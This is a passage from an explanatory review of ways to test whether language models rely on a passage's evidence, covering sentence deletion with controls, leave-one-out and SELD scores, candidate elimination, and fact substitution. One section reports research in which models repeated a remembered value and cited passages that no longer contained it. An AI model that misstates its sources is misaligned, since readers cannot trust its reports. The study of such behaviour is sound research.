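*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asked 31 newer models to list all the wrong candidates. A model earned credit for each wrong candidate on its list, but nothing if the list included the right one. Some models, including those in the Llama 3.1 family, tended not to eliminate anything. Within a family, larger models and those that reason before answering were less likely to eliminate the answer they chose when asked normally.

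Elimination can also help when the experimenter carries it out. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed every candidate to which a model gave a below-average log-probability, then asked the model again with the shorter list. Across six models, average accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro and from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions. The models had already rated the removed candidates as unlikely, but keeping them in the list still lowered accuracy. Telling a model to do the elimination itself seems less useful, since prompts of this type did poorly among the 17 that *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) compared on thermodynamics questions.

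None of these experiments removed evidence from a passage. They make answering by elimination a realistic possibility for current language models, more so than for the 2018 networks, but they don't measure how often a model does this when a sentence is missing.

### Separating elimination from other routes

Further changes to the input can help to separate the routes. Suppose that the evidence sentence is already gone and the model still answers correctly. The table shows what should happen to that answer, in the ideal case, after one more change:

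| Source of the right answer | Remove the rest of the plot | Make the wrong candidates more plausible | Remove all the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clue in another sentence | lost | kept | kept |
| The wording of the right candidate | kept | kept | lost |
| Rejecting candidates that the plot rules out | lost | lost | lost |
| Rejecting candidates that are unlikely in any story | kept | lost | lost |
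| Memory of the film | kept | kept | kept |

For the question about Sam and Rosie, one could replace Erebor and Mordor with Bree and Rivendell, where a hobbit might marry. This would make a model less accurate if it had chosen the Shire by ruling out unlikely places, but not if it had found a clue in the plot.

Real cues are more complicated than those in the table, because some depend on how the candidates relate to each other. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the hidden question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the candidates were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only candidate that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. New wrong candidates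 can add or remove such a cue, so the experimenter should measure the options-only baseline again after changing them.

#### Adding more wrong candidates

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the candidate answers from several questions into one pool, which makes it harder to find the right answer by elimination. It interprets the resulting drop in accuracy as the part of a model's score that came from elimination. On reading comprehension, the six models that had scored above 80% in the normal format lost at most 14 points, while the five below 77% lost between 15 and 24. gpt-oss-120b had been 3.5 points ahead of Gemma 3 12B in the normal format but fell behind it in the pooled format.

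Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of handling a long list rather than from elimination. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that accuracy falls steadily as the list of candidates grows, even with methods such as step-by-step reasoning. But models recovered about a third of their loss on one dataset when the pool mixed questions about different passages, so the plausibility of the added candidates matters as well as their number.

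#### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

In another design, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers", so that a model could be right only by eliminating every other option. On the English version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-R1-70B and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Since 9% is far below chance, GPT-3.5-Turbo must have been avoiding the phrase. The researchers suggest that models have learned from ordinary tests that "none of the others" is seldom right.

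Models can also be biased toward "none of the above". In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models that reason before answering chose it 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Training can change such preferences. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" became the right answer, but further training brought it back to 57.7%. Measuring elimination this way also requires counting how often a model chooses "none of the above" when another answer is right.

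#### Asking for a free answer

The simplest way to rule out both elimination and cues in the candidates is to withhold the candidates. Chandak and colleagues had models answer in their own words, and a second language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer. They tested this method on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge's agreement with the program was 0.97, even when the judge was a small model. When the same answering model was marked on multiple-choice answers instead, agreement with the program was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right candidate but could not produce the answer itself.

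The difference between the two formats also reflects recognition, not just elimination. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions about the news to six chatbots, once with five candidate answers and once with none. It attributes the advantage of the multiple-choice format partly to elimination and partly to recognition, since an answer is easier to recognise than to recall. Someone may recognise "the Grey Havens" in a list without being able to recall the name.

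One can show a current language model the shortened plot and ask "Where does Sam marry Rosie?" without listing any places. If it answers "the Shire", it either found a clue in the remaining sentences or already knew the story, since it had no candidates to eliminate and no candidate wording to go on. The Stuttgart networks can only score candidates, so nobody could have run this check on them.

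## Deleting the evidence sentence and a matched control sentence

To separate the loss of evidence from the harm that any deletion can do, an experimenter can add a control deletion, which takes out a comparable sentence that is not evidence. With the full passage and a run without any passage, this gives four conditions for every question. The figures below are invented, for a reader model answering questions with five candidates:

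| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 82% |
| Evidence sentence deleted | 34% |
| Control sentence deleted | 78% |
| No passage | 33% |

Deleting the evidence sentence lowers accuracy by 48 points, and deleting the control sentence lowers it by 4, so about 44 of the 48 points come from losing the evidence. Without the evidence sentence, the model scores only one point higher than with no passage, so it gets almost nothing from the other sentences. Its remaining advantage over guessing must come mostly from the candidates or from parametric memory.

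Now suppose that accuracy after the control deletion is 60% instead. Deleting the evidence sentence still lowers accuracy by 48 points, but deleting the control now lowers it by 22, which leaves 26 points specific to the evidence. The control deletion may have this effect because the model is sensitive to any gap in the text, or because the control was poorly chosen, for example if it named the person whom the evidence sentence calls "he". Deleting several different controls in turn would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that is sensitive to any gap should lose accuracy whichever control is missing.

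The 26 points may also be too low. If losing the evidence alone lowers the model's score to what it gets without the passage, the gap left by the deletion can't lower it further, so subtracting the full 22 points for that gap subtracts too much.

A good control sentence resembles the evidence sentence in length and position, and preferably in how many words it shares with the question. For the question about where Sam and Rosie marry, a sentence about a distant battle would be a weak control. A sentence saying that Sam missed Rosie on his travels would be better, since it mentions both of them but doesn't answer the question.

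A model can score lower with an irrelevant passage than with no passage. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions with different kinds of text. It scored 67% with no text, 84% with the evidence, 77% with about half of the evidence sentences removed and 53% with evidence for a different question. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, irrelevant text lowered the score only from 73% to 70%. A model could therefore also score lower with a passage stripped of its evidence than with no passage. A fifth condition with an unrelated passage of the same length would show whether distraction is the reason.

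### The same amount of text with and without the evidence

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, made a similar comparison with a current model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. They cut each document to two short versions with the same number of sentences, about a quarter of the original. One version kept all the annotated evidence for a claim and the other kept none. The model then judged whether the text supported the claim. The claims came from FEVER, which covers Wikipedia articles, and Evidence Inference, which covers clinical trials.

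| Claims | Full text | Short text with the evidence | Short text without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, all | 95% | 95% | 45% |
| FEVER, true claims | 94% | 94% | 21% |
| FEVER, false claims | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Evidence Inference, all | 90% | 90% | 72% |

Removing three quarters of the document did not measurably hurt performance as long as the evidence stayed. The FEVER texts with evidence were about 10% longer in tokens than those without it, but a difference of 11 tokens can hardly explain a 50-point gap.

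The entire drop in accuracy comes from true claims. When the evidence is missing, the model tends to answer that the text does not support the claim, which is sensible but counts as wrong for a true claim and right for a false one. The size of the drop therefore depends on the mix of true and false claims, and a test made up only of false claims would have shown no drop.

The answer format also matters. On LoCoMo, a set of four-choice questions about long conversations, gpt-6-luna scored 97.7% with the evidence and 85.1% without it. It scored 81.4% without any of the conversation, so it could choose most of the correct answers from the questions and answer choices alone. When Yao and colleagues wrote harder wrong answers, the score without the conversation fell to 60.2%.

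They also ran the test in reverse on MultiRC, putting some deleted sentences back where an answer had been right on the full passage but wrong after the cut. Restoring evidence corrected 46% of these answers, while restoring the same number of sentences that were not evidence for any question corrected 20%. In the cases where the restored evidence included all that had been deleted for the question, the figures were 86% and 21%. The evidence therefore doesn't account for all of the recovery.

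### Leave-one-out scores

Unlike accuracy, a leave-one-out score also registers changes too small to alter which answer comes first. Earlier examples used the plain fall in probability, but researchers usually take logarithms:

leave-one-out score of sentence *i* = log *p*(answer | full passage) − log *p*(answer | passage without sentence *i*)

With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 gives a score of −0.05 + 0.60 = 0.55. A score of 0.69 means the probability halved, and a negative score means the deletion made the answer more likely. Logarithms are convenient because a language model produces an answer token by token, and the log probability of the whole answer is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

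Computing the score for a wrong answer can also show which sentence led the model to it. But the score measures ratios, so a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45, although the first hardly affects the model's answer. The score needs control deletions as much as accuracy does.

Because the exact calculation needs a separate run for every sentence, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

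- **Reusing earlier computation.** These language models process text from left to right, so deleting sentence 20 does not affect their computation for the first 19. Storing those results saves about half the work and leaves the scores the same, apart from rounding.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The method deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps only those whose loss mattered most, and then tests their sentences one by one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
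- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates how likely the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. Its scores can stand in for the large model's, or serve to discard unimportant sentences before the large model scores the rest.

Together the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. Using a smaller model is the riskiest shortcut for a test of necessity. If the large model has memorized a fact that the small one can get only from the sentence, testing the small one will overstate how necessary the sentence is for the large one.

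ContextCite, which came up earlier in connection with repeated facts, needs fewer runs for a different reason. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random sets of sentences, record the probability *p* of the original answer each time, and fit this formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. Suppose *b* is −1.39, the sentence about the wedding has a weight of 4.33, and every other weight is zero. The formula then gives "the Shire" a probability of 0.95 with the sentence and 0.20 without it.

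The fitting procedure assumes that only a few sentences matter and pushes most weights to zero, so it needs few runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 deletions for a text of 98 sentences, while the exact calculation would have taken 99 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was about equal to the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately.

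Each random deletion in ContextCite removes about half the text, so a sentence's weight describes what it contributes to a heavily cut passage. That contribution can differ from the effect of deleting only that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the exact leave-one-out calculation as the best possible method for finding the single sentence whose deletion is most damaging.

Neither shortcut guarantees accuracy. The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* does if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of many partial deletions shrink quickly as more of them are combined. Under this assumption, the number of model calls needed for a given precision does not grow with the length of the text. The paper's experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unclear how well the assumption holds for much larger models.

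### Evidence loss behind an unchanged answer

A leave-one-out score tracks a single answer, which may hardly change when the evidence is removed. Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, use the term "silent evidence loss" for cases where a text loses evidence but the model's answer stays the same. They were interested in programs that shorten texts for language models, where a common check is whether the answer has changed.

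Their main test has the best-matched controls of the studies here. It uses 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts. For each question, the researchers compare one version of the text without a sentence that annotators marked as supporting the answer and another without a non-supporting sentence of exactly the same token length from the same paragraph. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched the sentences separately for each of four reader models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 985 to 1,186 questions had a suitable control, for a total of 4,459 pairs.

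In the data that Lei and Liu used to develop their method, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of pairs. These figures include answers that were wrong from the start, so they are not residual accuracies.

To detect the loss, Lei and Liu look at everything the model might have said. Before a language model writes the first token of its answer, it assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary. They subtract the average from each of these values and compare the resulting list for the full text, **a**, with the list for the shortened text, **b**:

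SELD = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖**a**‖ is the square root of the sum of **a**'s squared entries. The fraction is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, so SELD is zero if they have the same pattern and grows as the patterns diverge.

An invented vocabulary of four words shows what this adds. The columns of place names give the log-probabilities after subtracting the average:

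| Text | Shire | Bree | Gondor | Mordor | Probability of "Shire" | SELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 1 | −2 | −5 | 0.993 | – |
| Control deleted | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Evidence deleted | 6 | −5 | 1 | −2 | 0.993 | 0.41 |

After the control deletion, the model is less confident, but its preferences keep the same proportions. The leave-one-out score is 0.09 and SELD is zero. After the evidence deletion, "Shire" is exactly as probable as before, so the leave-one-out score is zero. But Gondor has moved from third place to second and Bree from second to last, and SELD rises to 0.41. The squared distance between two lists separates into the same two parts:

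‖**a** − **b**‖² = (‖**a**‖ − ‖**b**‖)² + 2‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖ × SELD

The first term is the change in overall confidence, and the second is the change in pattern. In the example, deleting the control sentence changes only the first term, and deleting the evidence sentence changes only the second.

Real deletions give less clear-cut results, but the score worked well. For pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer, Lei and Liu counted how often each measure was higher for the evidence deletion than for its control. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

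| Measure | Evidence deletion scored higher |
|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's log-likelihood, per token | 53.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 70.3% |
| SELD | 82.7% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also compares whole distributions, but likely tokens dominate it. Much of the useful signal was in tokens the model would almost never produce. Leaving out the 1,000 most likely tokens did not reduce SELD's success rate, while using only the ten most likely reduced it by about nine points.

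The comparison is somewhat biased against the fall in likelihood. Lei and Liu acknowledge that selecting pairs whose answer did not change removes the cases in which a measure based on that answer works best. When the answer did change, SELD outperformed the fall in likelihood by only about five points.

In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 was asked whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. It correctly answered "No" with the full text, and still did so when either the sentence giving Lang's birthplace or a control sentence about an expedition was deleted. Log-likelihood fell by about 0.000005 without the birthplace sentence and 0.037 without the expedition sentence, so by this measure the irrelevant sentence mattered more. SELD correctly scored the birthplace deletion higher. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, but in 528 pairs with unchanged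 answers, SELD did not score the evidence deletion above its control.

Sentences matched in length may still differ in how relevant they are to the question. A program trained to judge relevance, given only the question and the deleted sentence, picked out the evidence in 75.7% of the same pairs without using the reader model. SELD did seven points better, so it detects more than that program does. But part of its success could come from detecting the removal of any sentence on the question's topic.

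#### Why the answers survived

Lei and Liu checked whether the models were recalling the answers from training. They looked at 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same after the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking person or thing. The reader model could answer correctly without any text in only 87 of these cases. Recall without any text therefore explains few of them, though the remaining text may help a model recall more. Others may be default answers, such as "No" to a question about whether two people share a birthplace. The deletions can't show where each answer came from, and changing the fact is a better test of that.

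MuSiQue, another set of questions requiring several facts, allows a stricter check because it includes versions of its texts that are labelled unanswerable, with other paragraphs replacing some of the original ones. When models had answered a question correctly with the original text, they gave the same answer with the unanswerable version 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. The largest model did so for 103 of 460 questions. MuSiQue's creators checked 50 cases by hand and agreed with the official labels in 45, so a few of these texts may have been answerable.

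Lei and Liu also made control versions of the MuSiQue texts that kept all the key paragraphs. When a model gave the same answer to the original, control and unanswerable versions, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time.

SELD needs the model's full output distribution. It works for comparing two equally long edits of the same text, but it did no better than chance at ranking ordinary shortened texts with unchanged answers by how much evidence they had kept.

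### Linguistics puzzles with a missing example

Prior knowledge should help less if each question comes with all the information needed to answer it. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks the solver to work out the rules and translate new phrases.

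They deleted one example from each puzzle, either at random or by a rule that looks for the most damaging one. The rule gives each example a score:

damage score of an example = number of questions that need a word found in no other example

A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its correct answer. In the puzzle on Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, only the third of six examples contains *hoti* ("is"). Two of the eight questions need that word, so the example's damage score is 2. By this criterion, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example whose removal made a question unanswerable.

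The researchers tested three leading models of early 2026 and told them to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" if they couldn't solve a question. In the first three columns of results, an abstention counts as zero:

| Model | All examples | Random example deleted | Most damaging example deleted | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
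| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 27.0% |

Only Gemini's fall from 73.0% to 66.2% was statistically significant. But these averages could not have changed much. In the Pali puzzle, for example, losing *hoti* can affect only two of the eight questions, so failing both would lower the score by at most 25 points. The random deletion is also an imperfect control, because it sometimes removes an example that matters.

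Results on some individual puzzles are more informative. Gemini answered seven of the eight questions in the Pali puzzle correctly (0.88) both before and after the deletion. It must therefore have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly, which it could have done without having memorised the puzzle. One of those questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, in which *hoti* is the missing word. The puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god, so a solver can guess that *hoti* means "is" and use it in the other question.

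#### The limits of the word criterion

The damage score doesn't account for clues like this. It also treats every string of letters between spaces as a unit, although many languages build words from recurring parts. In Permyak, spoken in Russia, *purtnis* means "their knife" and *purtəla* means "for the sake of my knife". A solver who loses one of these words can still learn the stem *purt* from the other. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that such words may be recoverable, but they still call the score a lower bound on the damage because they argue that every part of a unique word must also be unique. The Permyak example contradicts that argument. The score can also underestimate the damage because it ignores word order and grammatical agreement. An example may be the only illustration of a rule even if all its words appear elsewhere.

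The models' judgments differed from the criterion. Majmudar and Filatova showed them the original puzzles with answers and asked whether those answers were still valid for the shortened versions. Of the 46 puzzles that the criterion classed as damaged, Gemini rejected the answers to 33, Claude to 28 and GPT-5.4 to 23.

Gemini sometimes solved puzzles it had judged unsolvable. It got every question right in Estonian, Welsh and Swedish after the most damaging deletion. A model could know these languages from training and so have more to go on than the examples. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On the Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Majmudar and Filatova find such gains hard to reconcile with reasoning from the examples, but they ran each version only once. Gemini's score on the Ulwa puzzle fell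 from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion it considered harmless, so some of these differences may be variation between runs.

#### Abstention

When allowed to abstain, GPT-5.4 did so on two of the 106 shortened puzzles, Gemini on six and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the model also abstained with all the examples present, the counts are zero, two and 21. In those 21 cases, Claude abstained about as often after random deletions (10) as after the most damaging ones (11).

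Current models are not always this reluctant to abstain. Yao and colleagues offered gpt-6-luna "not enough info" as one of three answers. When a random cut had removed all of a claim's evidence, the model chose it for 81% of FEVER claims and 62% of Evidence Inference claims. The model and task were different, but the wording of the choice may matter too. "Not enough info" was an ordinary answer there, whereas the puzzle solvers had to give up on a question to write "N/A". The missing word in a puzzle may also be easy to guess, which would give a model less reason to abstain.

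### Explaining the contrast with the 2018 result

The networks in Blohm and colleagues' test lost about 48 points of accuracy when one sentence was deleted, while most answers in Lei and Liu's pairs stayed the same and the puzzle scores barely changed. These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. An answer that is wrong both before and after a deletion counts as unchanged for Lei and Liu but adds nothing to residual accuracy. The puzzle averages include many questions that the deletion could not have affected. A film question usually had only one evidence sentence, so deleting it could turn a right answer wrong.

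The studies also differed in how they chose the sentence. Blohm and colleagues deleted the sentence that the network had weighted most heavily. Lei and Liu deleted a sentence that annotators had marked, whether or not the model relied on it, and other supporting sentences usually remained in the text. Majmudar and Filatova chose examples by counting words, which is even weaker evidence of what a model relied on.

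Newer models also have more ways to answer without the evidence sentence than the 2018 networks did. A current language model may recall the fact from training, infer it from the rest of the text, or give a plausible default answer.

But model age cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-6-luna fell from 94% to 21% on true FEVER claims when all their evidence was missing, a larger drop than in 2018. The same model lost less than 13 points on the LoCoMo questions, where it could reject implausible candidates. How much a deletion hurts evidently depends on whether it removes all the evidence and on what the answer format lets the model do without it.

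Running the four conditions on MovieQA with a current language model would remove the difference in task. The score without a plot would be especially important because it would show how many questions the model can answer from memory or from the candidate answers alone.

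## Changing the fact instead of deleting the sentence

If a model that knows *The Lord of the Rings* still answers "the Shire" after we delete the evidence sentence, it may have ignored the sentence from the start, or it may have taken the answer from the sentence the first time and from parametric memory the second. We can tell these apart by changing the fact in the summary so that it contradicts the model's memory.

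### Writing "Bree" for "the Shire"

Value substitution replaces a fact in the passage with a false one. For the question about Sam and Rosie it works like this:

1. Ask the question with the original summary, and continue only if the model answers "the Shire".
2. Choose a false value of the same kind. Bree is a good choice because hobbits live there too.
3. Replace "the Shire" everywhere in the summary, so that the evidence sentence becomes "The Hobbits return to Bree where Sam marries Rosie Cotton."
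4. Ask the same question again and see which place the model names.

If the question comes with candidate answers, both places must be on the list, so Bree would have to take the place of Erebor, for example. There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Bree | The model took the answer from the edited sentence | A lucky guess, if Bree is on a list |
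| The Shire | The model answered from memory | The edit missed a mention or a clue, or the model read "Bree" and rejected it |
| Both | The model read "Bree" and also knows the original | It found the original value somewhere in the text |
| Neither | The edit disrupted the model's reading | The model guessed, or misread the passage for some other reason |

"Bree" is the most informative answer because no version of the story has Sam marrying there, so the model is unlikely to have recalled it from memory. It still doesn't prove comprehension. The crude word-matching program described earlier would also switch to Bree, since the edited sentence shares the most words with that candidate.

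The answer "The Shire" is informative only if the model could have known the true answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements about capitals, authors, companies and other subjects. Some small models almost never gave a book's true author when the text named a false one. This may not reflect careful reading, because the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the authors without the false statement either. A run without any passage is therefore as useful here as in a deletion test.

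A third answer, such as Gondor, is the hardest to interpret. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, keeping each text consistent. All nine models tested became less accurate, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers were the old answer. Unfamiliar facts evidently make a text harder to use even when the model doesn't fall back on the familiar ones. Several models were less accurate with about half of the details replaced than with all of them replaced, perhaps because the remaining real details conflicted with the invented ones. Putting Bree into an otherwise familiar story creates the same kind of mixture.

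### Entity substitution

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their opening example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

They automated the procedure. A program finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. Using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, they counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else, and calculated a memorization ratio:

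memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives 20 original answers, 50 substitute answers and 30 others, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. This ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so it may not reflect how much the edit disrupted the model.

A T5 language model trained on the Natural Questions dataset often gave neither the substitute answer nor the original. It rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original at most about 20% of the time. In a sample of 40 of its other answers, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when an edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

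Longpre and colleagues also ran something like a control deletion by replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The fact stayed the same, but the model still gave an answer that was neither name at least 15% of the time. Part of the effect of a substitution therefore comes from the edit itself, so a test with "Bree" should include, for comparison, an edit that doesn't change the fact.

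Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. But when Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. So a high ratio doesn't mean that a model can't use the passage.

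Automatic edits can produce strange text. Human graders found 84% of passages fluent after a random substitution of the same type, compared with 98% of the originals. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset built in the same way, screens its edits more closely. The new name must be of the same type as the old one and between 0.3 and 3 times as long. The program then discards any edited passage that fails a quality check.

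### Cited answers that contradict the passages

Abbas and colleagues used substitution to study citations that misstate where an answer came from. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama 3.1, all with published weights. They gave each model 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and asked for answers with citations. If an answer contained a number that also appeared in the passages, usually a year, they replaced that number throughout the passages and asked again. They classed a claim as contextual if the model now gave the new value and as parametric if it repeated the old one. They discarded answers that contained neither value and, with one exception discussed below, answers that contained both.

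| Model | Claims classified | Old value repeated | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In one case, the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of those passages. In another, it followed the passages and wrote that Apple had released the first iPhone in 1967.

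The models above 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims that repeated the old value, about as often as for the other claims. The edit had removed that value from every passage, so the cited text didn't contain it.

The rate rises with model size within the Qwen family, although the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models are hard to distinguish statistically. Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so model family matters too. The smallest model's low rate may be partly due to its limited knowledge.

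Most claims followed the passages, but these rates cover only answers with a number to change. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset had such a number, compared with 16.5% and 21.8% in two other datasets, whose questions call for long explanations or lists. In those two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the old value in only four and three cases, too few for a useful estimate.

### What a model knows and what it uses

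For Qwen2.5-7B, Abbas and colleagues' run without any passages divides the claims as follows:

| | Followed the edited passages | Repeated the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the old value without passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The first row contains 220 claims that the model could make without the passage, and it still followed the passage for 191 of them (87%). The model was more than four times as likely to repeat a fact that contradicted the passage if it could state that fact unaided (13.2% compared with 2.9%), but that ability alone was a poor predictor of whether it would use the fact or the passage.

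The six claims in the last cell are odd because the model repeated values it could not produce unaided. The rest of the passage may have helped it recall them. Some could also be errors by the comparison program, which once matched "1982" inside "1982-83".

Deletion can't easily separate those 191 claims from the 29 beside them, because the model can supply the value from memory in both groups.

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group. Here, remembered claims should have lower leave-one-out scores than claims read from the passage, because the model doesn't need the passage for claims it remembers. Suppose two remembered claims score 0.1 and 0.6, and three read claims score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The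 remembered claim has the lower score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

That is about the best leave-one-out scores achieved in the real data, and for some models they were close to chance (0.5). Removing all the passages at once gave 0.619 to 0.751. A program that checks whether a passage supports a claim, the usual way to verify citations, averaged 0.514.

The best methods averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the position of the disputed number rather than over the whole sentence. Even so, Abbas and colleagues conclude that their own version measures what a model knew rather than what it used. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.812 on claims the model could not produce unaided but only 0.651 on claims it could, where telling reading from remembering matters most. It was also too inaccurate to use for warnings,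 because more than half of the flags were wrong on every model, however few claims the researchers flagged.

A model can follow a false passage without losing the original fact. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news questions with passages that supported a false answer, and changed only the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly under one instruction but gave the false answer when told to check the passage and treat it as the main source. When warned that the passage might be misleading and told to put its own knowledge first, it answered 546 of the 552 correctly.

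### How the edit affects the result

Abbas and colleagues' first results were too high because they had changed the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might now give the year as 2029, but a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. The researchers discovered this when people who judged the answers without seeing the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. They then edited the titles too and excluded cases where the old value appeared in the question. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%, Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 12.4% to 6.5%, and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%.

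In the summary about Sam and Rosie, an overlooked line about their children growing up in the Shire could cause the same error. Replacing the name everywhere would still leave some clues, and even a hint might be enough, since a reader could work out where hobbits usually marry.

The size of the edit matters as well. These are the shares of claims that repeated the old value when the researchers moved dates by different amounts:

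| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may read a false date and reject it as absurd, which is good judgement rather than a failure to read. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues say their test really measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest edits come closest to testing where an answer came from. Even with those edits, a model may have read the new date and still answered with its own.

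The largest Qwen model sometimes included an objection to the source in its answer. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and that the source might contain an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers with an edited value, it gave both values and an objection. Llama did so five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Implausible dates can't be the only reason, because the 14-billion-parameter model's answers still included objections in 43 cases after the smallest edits, none of which produced an impossible date.

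These objections are good evidence of both reading and remembering, so putting them in either category loses information. The main results count them as contextual because the answers state the new value. Without them, the model's rate would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. People who checked a sample of the model's answers often put such cases in the other category. A majority of the checkers disagreed with the automatic label on 20 answers, 15 of which followed the passage while objecting to it.

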